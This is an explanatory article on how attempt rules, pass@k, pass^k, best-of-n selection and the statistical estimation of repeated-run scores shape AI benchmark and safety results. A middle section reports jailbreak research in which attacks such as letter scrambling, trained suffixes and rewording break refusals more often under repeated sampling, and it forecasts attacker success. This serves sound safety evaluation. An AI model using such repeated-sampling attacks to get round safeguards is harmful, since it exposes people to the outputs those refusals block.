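# How repeated attempts and best-of-n selection change what AI capability and safety scores mean

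## What a score over several attempts measures

Developers, governments and researchers test large language models by setting them tasks and counting successes, such as a working piece of software, a correctly changed hotel booking, or a refusal to help with a weapon. The published result is usually a single percentage. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, that percentage depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows, what carries over from one attempt to the next, and who or what picks the answer that counts. For example, a model that solves a task one time in ten will usually fail on a single attempt, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in fifty attempts.

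A test's *attempt rule* specifies how many attempts the model gets, what carries over from one to the next, when they stop, and how they combine into one result. Some coding benchmarks credit a model for any success among many attempts, some customer-service benchmarks require success every time, and a test of safety training may check whether a refused request succeeds on the hundredth repetition. All of these rules are defensible, but readers go wrong when they use a score produced under one rule to answer a question that needs another.

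### Why the same model gives different answers

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model uses these probabilities to pick one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, while at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. The model bases each new token on the text so far, so one different word near the start can lead to a different answer.

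Models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, although the answer should be the same every time. Servers process many requests together, and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, explains that the order of the calculations changes with the number of requests and the hardware. This causes small rounding differences, which occasionally change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to changing load on the servers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions in the company's test. All 1,000 matched once the software made the calculation independent of how many requests ran together.

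Agents, meaning models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, have more opportunities to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automated tests. Runs of the same agent on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to different solutions. The score for the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate this variation, and in one setup it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score to 20.4%, from 31.4% at the recommended temperature.

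### Attempts, checkers and success rates

An *attempt* is one complete try at a task, from a stated starting point to a scored result. This is easy to pin down for a short question but takes more care for an agent. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, count a whole run as one trial, including each time the agent executes its code, sees it fail and rewrites it, so an agent can make a dozen corrections within its first attempt.

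Each attempt at a task has to start from the same conditions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Before every attempt, the software restores the company's database and opens a fresh tool session, because a refund left over from the last attempt would make the next one a different task. Some variation remains by design, as another language model plays the customer and words its replies a little differently each time. Computing resources also have to stay the same. In internal experiments, the AI developer Anthropic found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks that agents carry out on a computer, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

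A *checker* decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a suite of software tests, a comparison of database records, another language model or a person. In tests of harmful requests, it is usually called a *judge*. Li and colleagues compare the final database with the one the task calls for, and they also examined whether laxer checkers would have passed 79,853 failed attempts. In 81% of these, the agent had finished cleanly and had used at least one tool that changes records. In 67%, its last tool response also showed no error, so a checker that looked no further would have passed two thirds of the failures. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tightened a checker in *CliniCARE-Bench*, where 16 systems audited patient records. When a correct verdict counted only if the system had taken no prohibited shortcut, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points and the ranking changed. A checker's mistakes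 affect every measure below, and more attempts give a faulty checker more chances to pass a wrong answer.

When the model, its settings, the starting point and the checker are fixed, each task has a *per-attempt success rate*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. These rates can vary widely between tasks in the same test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems on which Codex, an early OpenAI model, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

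### The measures

Call the per-attempt success rate p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and all succeed with probability pᵏ. The standard measures average over the tasks in the test:

- pass@1 = average of p, the mean success rate of a single attempt.
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
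- pass^k = average of pᵏ, the probability that all k attempts succeed. People read it aloud as "pass hat k".
- ASR@k, the attack success rate at k = the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts gets a response that the judge rates harmful. Its expected value follows the pass@k formula, with p now standing for the probability of a harmful response.

Take Codex's three problems and allow ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is practically 100% on the first problem, 84% on the second and 5% on the third, so pass@10 is 63%. Ten successes in a row have a 35% chance on the first problem and next to none on the others, so pass^10 is 12%. The average for a single attempt is 36%. It is tempting to put that 36% straight into the pass@k formula, and the answer would be 99%, wildly wrong, because the calculation then treats a nearly impossible problem as one of average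 difficulty. The power has to come before the averaging. (Evaluators never know p exactly, and estimating these quantities from a limited number of runs takes some care of its own.)

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of agents in retail and airline customer service, introduced pass^k, the newer of the two measures. The paper's rationale was that pass@k measures whether an agent can find a solution, while customer service requires reliability and consistency.

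Many reports give an attack success rate without stating k. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term's meaning varies between studies and within them, depending on how the evaluator combines individual results. One study sends each request once, while another draws several responses and scores the one that looks most harmful. They liken comparing the two rates to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

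### Two models with the same average

Suppose a test has ten tasks. Model A solves each task half the time, while Model B always solves five and never solves the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, and more testing won't distinguish them on that measure.

With five attempts per task, model A has a (1/2)⁵ chance, about 3%, of failing all five, so its pass@5 is about 97%. It has the same chance of succeeding on all five, so its pass^5 is about 3%. Model B solves the same five tasks however many attempts it gets, so both of its scores stay at 50%.

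The example is artificial, but the results of Li and colleagues contain a pair of real models that lean the same two ways:

| Model | Attempts (k) | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Model B | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% |

On a single attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, score less than one point apart, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Astra solved 231 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts and 147 in none, so its outcome varied on the other 129, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. (The pass^20 figures are slightly higher than the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, because Li and colleagues give partial credit for tasks with, for example, 19 successes.) Astra is by far the better choice for someone who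 needs bookings to go through correctly every day, while Kimi-K3 is better for someone who can make 20 attempts and recognise a good one.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives a common rule of thumb that pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by the tenth attempt. This is roughly right for tasks with middling success rates, like model A's, but wrong for model B. It would also be a poor guide to Astra, which failed all 20 attempts at each of 147 tasks.

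### Ever, how often, always

A score over several attempts can measure whether a model can ever do something, how often it does it, or whether it always does it. Each of these needs its own formula.

| Question | Measure | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model ever do this? | pass@k, or ASR@k for harmful requests | Given k attempts, at least one succeeds on this share of tasks |
| How often does it? | pass@1 | A single attempt succeeds this often, averaged over tasks |
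| Does it always? | pass^k | Given k attempts, every one succeeds on this share of tasks |

Anthropic's guide describes developers who start with tasks their agent mostly fails, asking "Can we do this at all?" Later, they keep the same tasks to guard against decline, asking "Can we still do this reliably?" An evaluator worried about misuse keeps asking the first question, because an attacker may need only one success.

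None of these measures is fully conclusive. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a run of failures does not show that it can't. On the hardest of the three Codex problems, with a success rate of 0.005, a batch of 100 attempts would contain no successes about 61% of the time. Similarly, a run of successes does not show that a model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 99% of the time will complete 20 attempts without a failure in about four batches out of five.

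Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses blindly is right a quarter of the time, but its pass@8 is 90%. So pass@k is evidence of ability only where guessing rarely works, as with a program that has to pass a decent set of tests.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k together, as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on performance. In their second setup, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% per attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Reporting both is good advice, but "bound" is a loose term because both figures would move further from the average with ten attempts instead of five. Neither is very informative unless k is also reported.

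### Resampling, retries and selection

The formulas assume *resampling*, which means asking again from the same starting point with nothing carried over. A *retry* is a new attempt after a failure, and it may start with material from the failed attempt, such as an error message, notes on what went wrong, or a half-repaired program. The second attempt then has a different success rate from the first, so formulas that use the same p for every attempt no longer give the right answer.

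In *best-of-n selection*, the model produces n answers and only the one that a *selector* ranks highest is scored. The selector might be a vote among the answers, a scoring model, a test suite or a person. A best-of-n score therefore measures the model and the selector together. Under the same checker, it cannot exceed pass@n, because the selector can pick a correct answer only if the model produced one.

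The measure now known as pass@k grew out of a system that combined retries, feedback and selection. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) tried to turn line-by-line descriptions of programs into working C++ code. Taking the most probable translation of every line gave an acceptable program about a quarter of the time. They then had the system assemble a candidate program, compile it, run it on public test cases, and use any compiler error to guide the next candidate. The trials were therefore retries with feedback, and the public tests were the selector. With a budget of 100 trials, the system succeeded on 44.7% of programs. Kulal and colleagues called this measure "success rate at B", where B is the budget. The system still had to submit a single final program, which also had to pass hidden tests not used in the search.

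Chen and colleagues, who credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, simplified it two years later and made it standard. They dropped the search and drew independent samples from Codex, counting a problem as solved if any sample passed its unit tests. A version called Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100. This time there were no hidden tests, so they used the same tests to choose a program and to check it. As they acknowledge, pass@k is equivalent to taking the best of k samples as chosen by an oracle that knows the tests in advance. This is fairer for programming than it sounds, because programmers do write tests and keep trying until the tests pass.

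Most of the gain disappears when there are no tests to select the sample. Chen and colleagues give the example of autocomplete, where a programmer wants one suggestion and has no tests for it yet. When they picked the sample with the model's highest average log-probability per token out of 100, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems. This method added 7 points to the single-sample score, compared with 40 for the oracle.

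Researchers now use pass@k outside programming. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, report pass@8 on competition mathematics, where a computer can check each final answer against a key. Someone with a new problem has no key. Hamdi and colleagues met the same difficulty in code for engineering simulations, where numerical errors can be hard to spot. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, reached a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%, but they note that the pass@3 score doesn't show whether the model can tell which of its programs is right. An engineer without a reference result can't tell which of three conflicting programs is right.

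## Estimating success over many attempts from a limited number of runs

The formulas for pass@k and ASR@k use each task's per-attempt success rate p, which evaluators never know. They have to estimate from the attempts they have run, for example using two successes in ten attempts at a task to estimate how often a batch of five would contain at least one success. Sometimes the batch they care about is larger than the number of attempts they ran. A company might try each harmful request in its test set 100 times but worry about an attacker who tries 1,000 times.

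### From a record of runs to pass@k

Call the number of runs n and the number of successes c. The obvious method is to use c/n in place of p, which gives the *plug-in* estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ. With two successes in ten runs, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Chen and colleagues used a different formula when they made pass@k standard:

pass@k for one task ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

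Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. For the same ten runs, this formula gives 78%.

It comes from imagining a random pick of k of the n runs, with no run picked twice. There are C(n, k) possible picks, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. In the example, 56 of the 252 possible picks of five runs (22%) contain only failures, so the estimate is 78%. Before the test is run, each pick has a (1 − p)ᵏ chance of containing only failures, because it consists of k separate attempts. The expected share of picks that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − p)ᵏ. This makes the estimator *unbiased*, meaning that if an evaluator repeated the whole test many times, the estimates would average out to the true pass@k.

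The plug-in estimate is equivalent to drawing k runs with replacement, so the same run can be drawn twice. A failed run will always fail when drawn again, whereas a new attempt might succeed. On average, the formula therefore overstates the chance that every attempt fails and underestimates pass@k. Mathematically, (1 − x)ᵏ is convex, so when c/n varies around p, the average of (1 − c/n)ᵏ is greater than (1 − p)ᵏ.

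The table below covers every possible result of ten runs at a task with a true success rate of 20% and a true pass@5 of 67%.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 30% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 9% | 98% | 92% |
| 5 or more | 3% | almost 100% | 97% or more |
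| Average | | 67% | 59% |

With exactly two successes, the plug-in estimate happens to be right and the unbiased one is too high. But the evaluator doesn't know in which row the plug-in estimate is right, and on average across the rows it is 8 points too low.

For pass^k, the plug-in estimate is biased in the opposite direction and makes an agent look more reliable than it is, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The plug-in estimate is (c/n)ᵏ, while the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). In their example of eight successes in ten runs, the plug-in estimate of pass^5 is 33% and the unbiased estimate is 22%.

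The unbiased formula needs at least k runs per task, and its estimates are very noisy with only k. With exactly k runs, there is only one way to choose k of them, so each task's estimate is either 0% or 100%. A task with a 10% success rate has a true pass@10 of 65%. For that task, Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance formula gives a standard error of 48 percentage points with 10 runs, 29 with 20 and 17 with 50. Averaging over 100 such tasks divides these errors by ten, which still leaves almost 5 points with 10 runs per task.

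A task with no successes in n runs gets an estimate of 0% for every k, and putting c/n into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero. This is false precision, because observing no successes can only put an upper bound on the success rate.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

Suppose two tests both have an average success rate of 1%. In the first, every task has a rate of 1%, so 100 attempts succeed at least once on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the tasks, or 63%. In the second, attempts always succeed on 1% of the tasks and never on the rest, so 100 attempts succeed on 1% of the tasks, the same as one attempt.

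For a given average success rate per attempt, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard. Differences in success rate between tasks can only lower it. It is lowest, and equal to that average, when each task is either always or never solved. A pass@1 of 1% is therefore compatible with any pass@100 between 1% and 63%, and only repeated runs on the same tasks can narrow that range.

Real tests fall between the extremes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of open models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems per attempt, and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. If every problem had had the same 0.02% rate, the second figure would have been about 86%. On competition mathematics, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%, where equal rates would have taken it to practically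 100%. (All eight Pythia models failed all 10,000 attempts at every programming-contest problem.)

The same pattern appeared on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every issue had the same chance of being fixed on each attempt, the model would have fixed close to 100% within 50 attempts. These models are all far behind today's, but variation in success rates between tasks limits how much any model gains from repeated attempts.

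### How failures fall when tasks differ

Brown and colleagues found that coverage, their name for pass@k, often followed a smooth curve as the number of samples, k, grew, with the logarithm of coverage roughly proportional to a power of k. The curve fit most models and tasks well but fit some poorly, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a power law is surprising here. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. This exponential decay is much faster than a power law, where failures shrink by a constant factor only each time the number of attempts is multiplied by ten. They confirmed the exponential decay by looking individually at 128 of Brown and colleagues'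 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests from an earlier experiment by Hughes and colleagues. The averages over the same problems and requests, however, mostly followed power laws.

This happens because easy tasks succeed early, so the remaining failures come increasingly from hard ones. A standard model assumes that success rates across tasks follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density at success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). A small α means that many tasks have success rates close to zero.

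Now pick a task at random and suppose that it fails j times in a row. The failures are evidence that the task is hard, and by Bayes' rule the distribution of its success rate becomes a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + j. The next attempt then succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, this chance is 9% on the first attempt, but after 100 failures it has dropped to 0.4%. The probability that all N attempts fail is the product of the separate chances of failure:

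failure after N attempts = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)

When j is large, the factor for attempt j is close to 1 − α/j, so that attempt lowers the logarithm of the product by about α/j. The sum of 1/j up to N grows like ln N, the natural logarithm of N. The logarithm of the failure rate therefore falls like α × ln N, so the failure rate is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The constant multiplying N^(−α) is Γ(α+β)/Γ(β), which is about 1.69 here. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

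| Attempts per task | Success if rates follow Beta(0.4, 4) | Success if every task has the same 9% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

With these parameters, each tenfold increase in attempts removes about 60% of the remaining failures once N is large. The curve never flattens completely, but each further reduction of this size takes ten times as many additional attempts as the one before.

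Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that a power law with exponent b appears at large k if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), so the success rates don't have to follow a Beta distribution exactly. The long-run trend therefore depends only on the hardest tasks. This explains an exception in the data on harmful requests, where the failure rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Those attacks succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

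To estimate pass@1,000 from a few dozen runs, a forecaster could extend a straight line through the early results on logarithmic axes, as many researchers have done. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this works badly in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on are not independent because they come from the same runs, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%.

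They instead fit a Beta distribution to the counts of successes and calculate pass@k from it. This model is called *beta-binomial* because each task's count is binomial, with a success rate drawn from a Beta distribution. They tested its predictions on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, using 10,000 samples per problem as the reference. Its predictions were closer to the reference than those of the straight line and of an earlier Beta fit, which was consistently too low at large k.

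### Predicting a thousand jailbreak attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same model to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Their method, SABER, has three steps. The evaluator makes n attempts at each harmful request and counts the successes, then fits α and β to the counts. The last step extends the observed result along the power law:

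predicted failure at N attempts = observed failure at n attempts × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.37, for example, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 0.43. Starting from the observed ASR@n corrects for some of the mismatch between the real success rates and the fitted curve.

The test used 159 requests from HarmBench and twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. One attack randomly scrambles letters and capitals, ADV-LLM uses a trained model to write suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1 uses a reasoning model to reword the request. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini. For each combination, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then randomly drew 100 of those attempts per request and predicted ASR@1000 from these alone.

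SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, for letter scrambling against GPT-4.1-mini with a language model as judge. The true figure there was 88.6%, SABER predicted 82.5%, and the plug-in estimate was 67.0%.

The plug-in estimate is a weak baseline because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with a success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 14% chance of producing none in 1,000. Still, an average error below 2 points is useful, and the method also did well with less data. In one combination, it predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05% from ten attempts per request, and the true value was 93.3%.

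The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. In the three cases that Feng and colleagues present, it used 200 attempts per request to predict totals of 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The errors of 4% to 19% are larger than the errors in the success rate because the success rate rises very slowly with more attempts near 95%.

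The ranking of the attacks depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as judge, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than letter scrambling on a single attempt, but letter scrambling had overtaken it within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, letter scrambling had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

The fitted parameters imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for letter scrambling, but α is lower for ADV-LLM (0.16 versus 0.37). ADV-LLM works very often on some requests and almost never on many others, so repetition helps it less. A tenfold increase in attempts removes about 31% of its remaining failures, compared with 57% for letter scrambling. A developer who compared the two attacks only on ASR@1 would defend against the wrong one if attackers can try hundreds of times.

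### What could break the extrapolation

Adding more tasks can't make up for too few runs on each. With 100 runs per task, different sets of success rates can produce nearly the same counts but different results at 10,000 attempts. A request with a 0.01% success rate per attempt has a 99% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, so it usually looks the same as a request that can't be broken. After 10,000 attempts, the first request has a 63% chance of having been broken, while the second still has none. The runs can't distinguish the two cases, so the forecast depends on the assumed distribution of success rates.

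A Beta distribution gives zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so under this model ASR@N always approaches 100% as N grows. In practice, a hard-coded filter might block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a share π of requests is unbreakable and the curve levels off at 1 − π, though π is difficult to estimate for the reason just given. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues found in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* that explicitly allowing for tasks with a success rate of zero was particularly informative on a coding test where many success rates were near zero.

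Feng and colleagues also checked whether the Beta distribution fitted their data. Nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. They attribute the poor fits to an excess of requests that almost always or almost never succeed. The marginal case had the 6-point error, while the two failures had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points, so a poor fit is a warning but does not predict the size of the error. Kazdan and colleagues point out that even with unlimited runs, the best-fitting Beta distribution can give the wrong pass@k if the true rates have another shape.

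Like the basic formulas, the model assumes resampling, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from refusals or a company that blocks an account after its tenth suspicious request. The fitted α and β apply only to one combination of attack, target model, judge and set of requests, and changing any of these requires a new fit.

Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extrapolate. The main test of SABER extrapolated by a factor of ten, to 1,000 attempts, on two fairly weak models. Kazdan and colleagues note that large developers need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond anything they could check. When SABER was wrong, it more often underestimated success than overestimated it, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. On this evidence, a tenfold extrapolation seems reasonable if the fit is decent, but a forecast for a million attempts would rest mostly on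 assumptions.

### Bayesian estimates, and the case against pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend dropping pass@k when the aim is to rank models. They propose Bayes@N instead. Its simplest version assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the test. After c successes in n runs, the estimate for a task is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so a task with no successes in ten runs gets about 8% instead of 0%. The score is the average of these estimates over all tasks, and the paper gives a formula for its uncertainty that works even for small tests.

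To compare two models, the evaluator divides the difference between their scores by the standard deviation of that difference, and ranks one model above the other only if the result exceeds a threshold, such as 1.645 for 95% confidence in the order. The method can also handle partial credit.

With equal numbers of runs per task, this score ranks models in the same order as their average success rates. Its advantages are that it provides error bars and avoids the noise of pass@k. According to the project page for *Don't Pass@k*, the work began when the team ranked eleven models on contest mathematics after eight trials per question, ran a ninth out of curiosity, and found that the ranking had changed. It changed again at 16 trials. On AIME'25, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the ranking had still not settled at 80 trials.

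On two other contests, Hariri and colleagues measured how many trials each method needed before its ranking stopped changing. Bayes@N needed about 44 trials on one and 27 on the other, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. When they compared 20 models on AIME'25 and let models tie when the data could not separate them, they found only 11 distinct ranks after 80 trials.

This is a good argument for error bars, but the comparison favours the average by design. The "correct" ranking was the one by average success rate over all 80 trials, so pass@k scored lower whenever it ordered the models differently, even if its order correctly reflected which model was more likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts. The results show that pass@k is an inefficient way to estimate a ranking by pass@1, but not which model is better for someone who can make many attempts.

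That can be a different model, as with GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, which were nearly tied on pass@1 but far apart on pass@20. On the same business tasks, Milletarì and Kundu also found a gap that shrank with more attempts. Additional training raised the average success rate of an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, by 4 to 15 points in all five areas of business. By pass@5 the difference from the original model was no longer statistically significant, and by pass@20 it had almost vanished. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

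Bayesian methods can also estimate pass@k, but the result depends heavily on the *prior*, the assumption about how likely different success rates are before any runs. If a task has no successes in ten runs, a prior that treats every success rate as equally plausible gives a 90% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts, which is far too optimistic for a hard test. Using the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution from the earlier example as the prior lowers the estimate to 57%.

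*Hierarchical* methods estimate the spread of success rates across all the tasks in the test and use it as the prior for each one, rather than relying on a hand-picked prior. The estimate for a task with few runs therefore also draws on results from the other tasks. Verine and colleagues use this approach to estimate pass@k curves from small numbers of samples. SABER's fitted distribution serves a similar purpose for a whole set of requests.

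Results from earlier versions of a model can also supply a prior. In a simulation by Hariri and colleagues, adding one to four old runs per question improved the ranking when there were few new runs. Adding eight or sixteen made it worse once more new runs were available, because the old model's results outweighed the new one's.

### Error bars when tasks and runs both vary

A score can change because the model answers differently on another day, or because the test contains different tasks. With M tasks and n runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of the average success rate as the sum of two parts:

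variance = τ²/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(n × M)

The first part comes from the choice of tasks, and τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. The second part comes from the randomness of individual runs. Running each task more times shrinks only the second part, while adding tasks shrinks both.

A common mistake is to treat every run as a new task. In an example by Milletarì and Kundu, 20 simulated tasks with 20 runs each give an average of 48%. The correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gives 2.5. Adding more runs per task keeps shrinking this incorrect estimate, even though the test still contains only 20 tasks.

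Whether the error bar should include the first part, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these particular tasks, their selection adds no uncertainty, and enough runs can make the error as small as needed. If the claim is about coding or customer service in general, the tasks are a sample and both parts count. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from that wider domain. Ten issues from the same software project provide less information than ten from different projects, and more runs do not correct a biased selection of tasks.

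The table compares three ways to spend 400 runs, assuming that success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for tasks in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 points | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

The same reasoning applies to pass@k and pass^k, with each task's pass@k or pass^k in place of its success rate. When comparing two models on the same tasks, it is best to subtract their results task by task before calculating the error, because this cancels out the effects of task difficulty that both models share.

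The usual way to turn a standard error into a confidence interval assumes that the average follows a bell curve. Hariri and colleagues warn that on small tests these intervals are often too narrow and can extend below 0% or above 100%. They prefer Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

### How many runs to buy

The table shows that, when new tasks are available, running more tasks once each gives a better estimate of the average success rate than repeating the same tasks. Repeated runs are useful when few tasks are available, or when the evaluator wants pass@k or pass^k, which a single run per task cannot provide.

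Detecting small differences between models takes many runs. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on a test of 30 questions. With 80 runs per question, they ranked the models correctly 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 runs per question, and 97.5% took about 285. Even then, the result would hold only for those 30 questions.

For pass@k within the budget, n should be well above k, as the standard errors of 48, 29 and 17 points for 10, 20 and 50 runs suggest. Forecasts beyond the budget work better with many tasks and a moderate number of runs each, because the aim is to learn the shape of the distribution. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Their real data weakly supported the same approach. With about 800 total attempts,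 the average forecast error was 3.0 points for 80 requests with ten attempts each, 3.5 for 40 requests with twenty, and 3.4 for 159 requests with five.

Evaluators can also choose which task to run next as results come in. At large k, a task that a model solves in a quarter of attempts and one it solves in three quarters are both nearly certain to be solved at least once, so extra runs to measure them more precisely are wasted. Kazdan and colleagues always give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. In simulations, this helped most when a test had many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. They could not isolate the benefit of this method on their real datasets, where the better statistical model might account for most of the improvement.

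The unbiased formula no longer works if the results determine when to stop. Suppose an evaluator runs a task with a 10% success rate until it succeeds once. The observed share of successes, c/n, will average 26%, because early successes end the runs while n is still small. A beta-binomial fit remains valid under Kazdan and colleagues' rule, since the choice of the next task depends only on results already in the data. Evaluators who use the unbiased formula should fix the number of runs in advance.

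## Picking the best of several answers or runs

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task and completes ten runs of a 100-task test. An evaluator with an answer key could pick a correct answer for every task that at least one run solved. The score would be 99.9%, which is the model's pass@10. Another evaluator might publish the highest of the ten total scores, which would be about 58%.

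Both practices are called "best of n". Picking the best answer to each question produces a better set of answers than any single run, much as a superscore combines a student's best section results from several sittings, but this depends on how well the selector can recognise a good answer. Picking the best run doesn't improve the answers, and the 8 extra points are luck.

### Four kinds of selector

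A perfect checker never accepts a wrong answer, so a system can keep trying until something passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of programs that check formal mathematical proofs. Such a program may run out of time on a correct proof, but then the system only has to try again. Most fields have no such checker, so developers use one of three substitutes.

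| Selector | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | The first answer it accepts | Rarely available |
| Public tests | The first answer that passes | Some wrong answers also pass |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | The most common answer may be wrong |
| Scoring model | The answer with the highest rating | It tends to pick answers it has overrated |

A majority vote needs no tests, but it works only for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. If a question has two plausible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 25 attempts will be right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers that to 15%. With more attempts, accuracy on each question moves toward 100% or 0%, and the overall score eventually stops changing.

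A scoring model can handle longer answers, such as programs, but its ratings contain errors, and the top-rated answer is likely to be one that the model greatly overrated. If quality and rating error both follow bell curves with the same spread, about half of the gap between the top answer's rating and the average rating is error.

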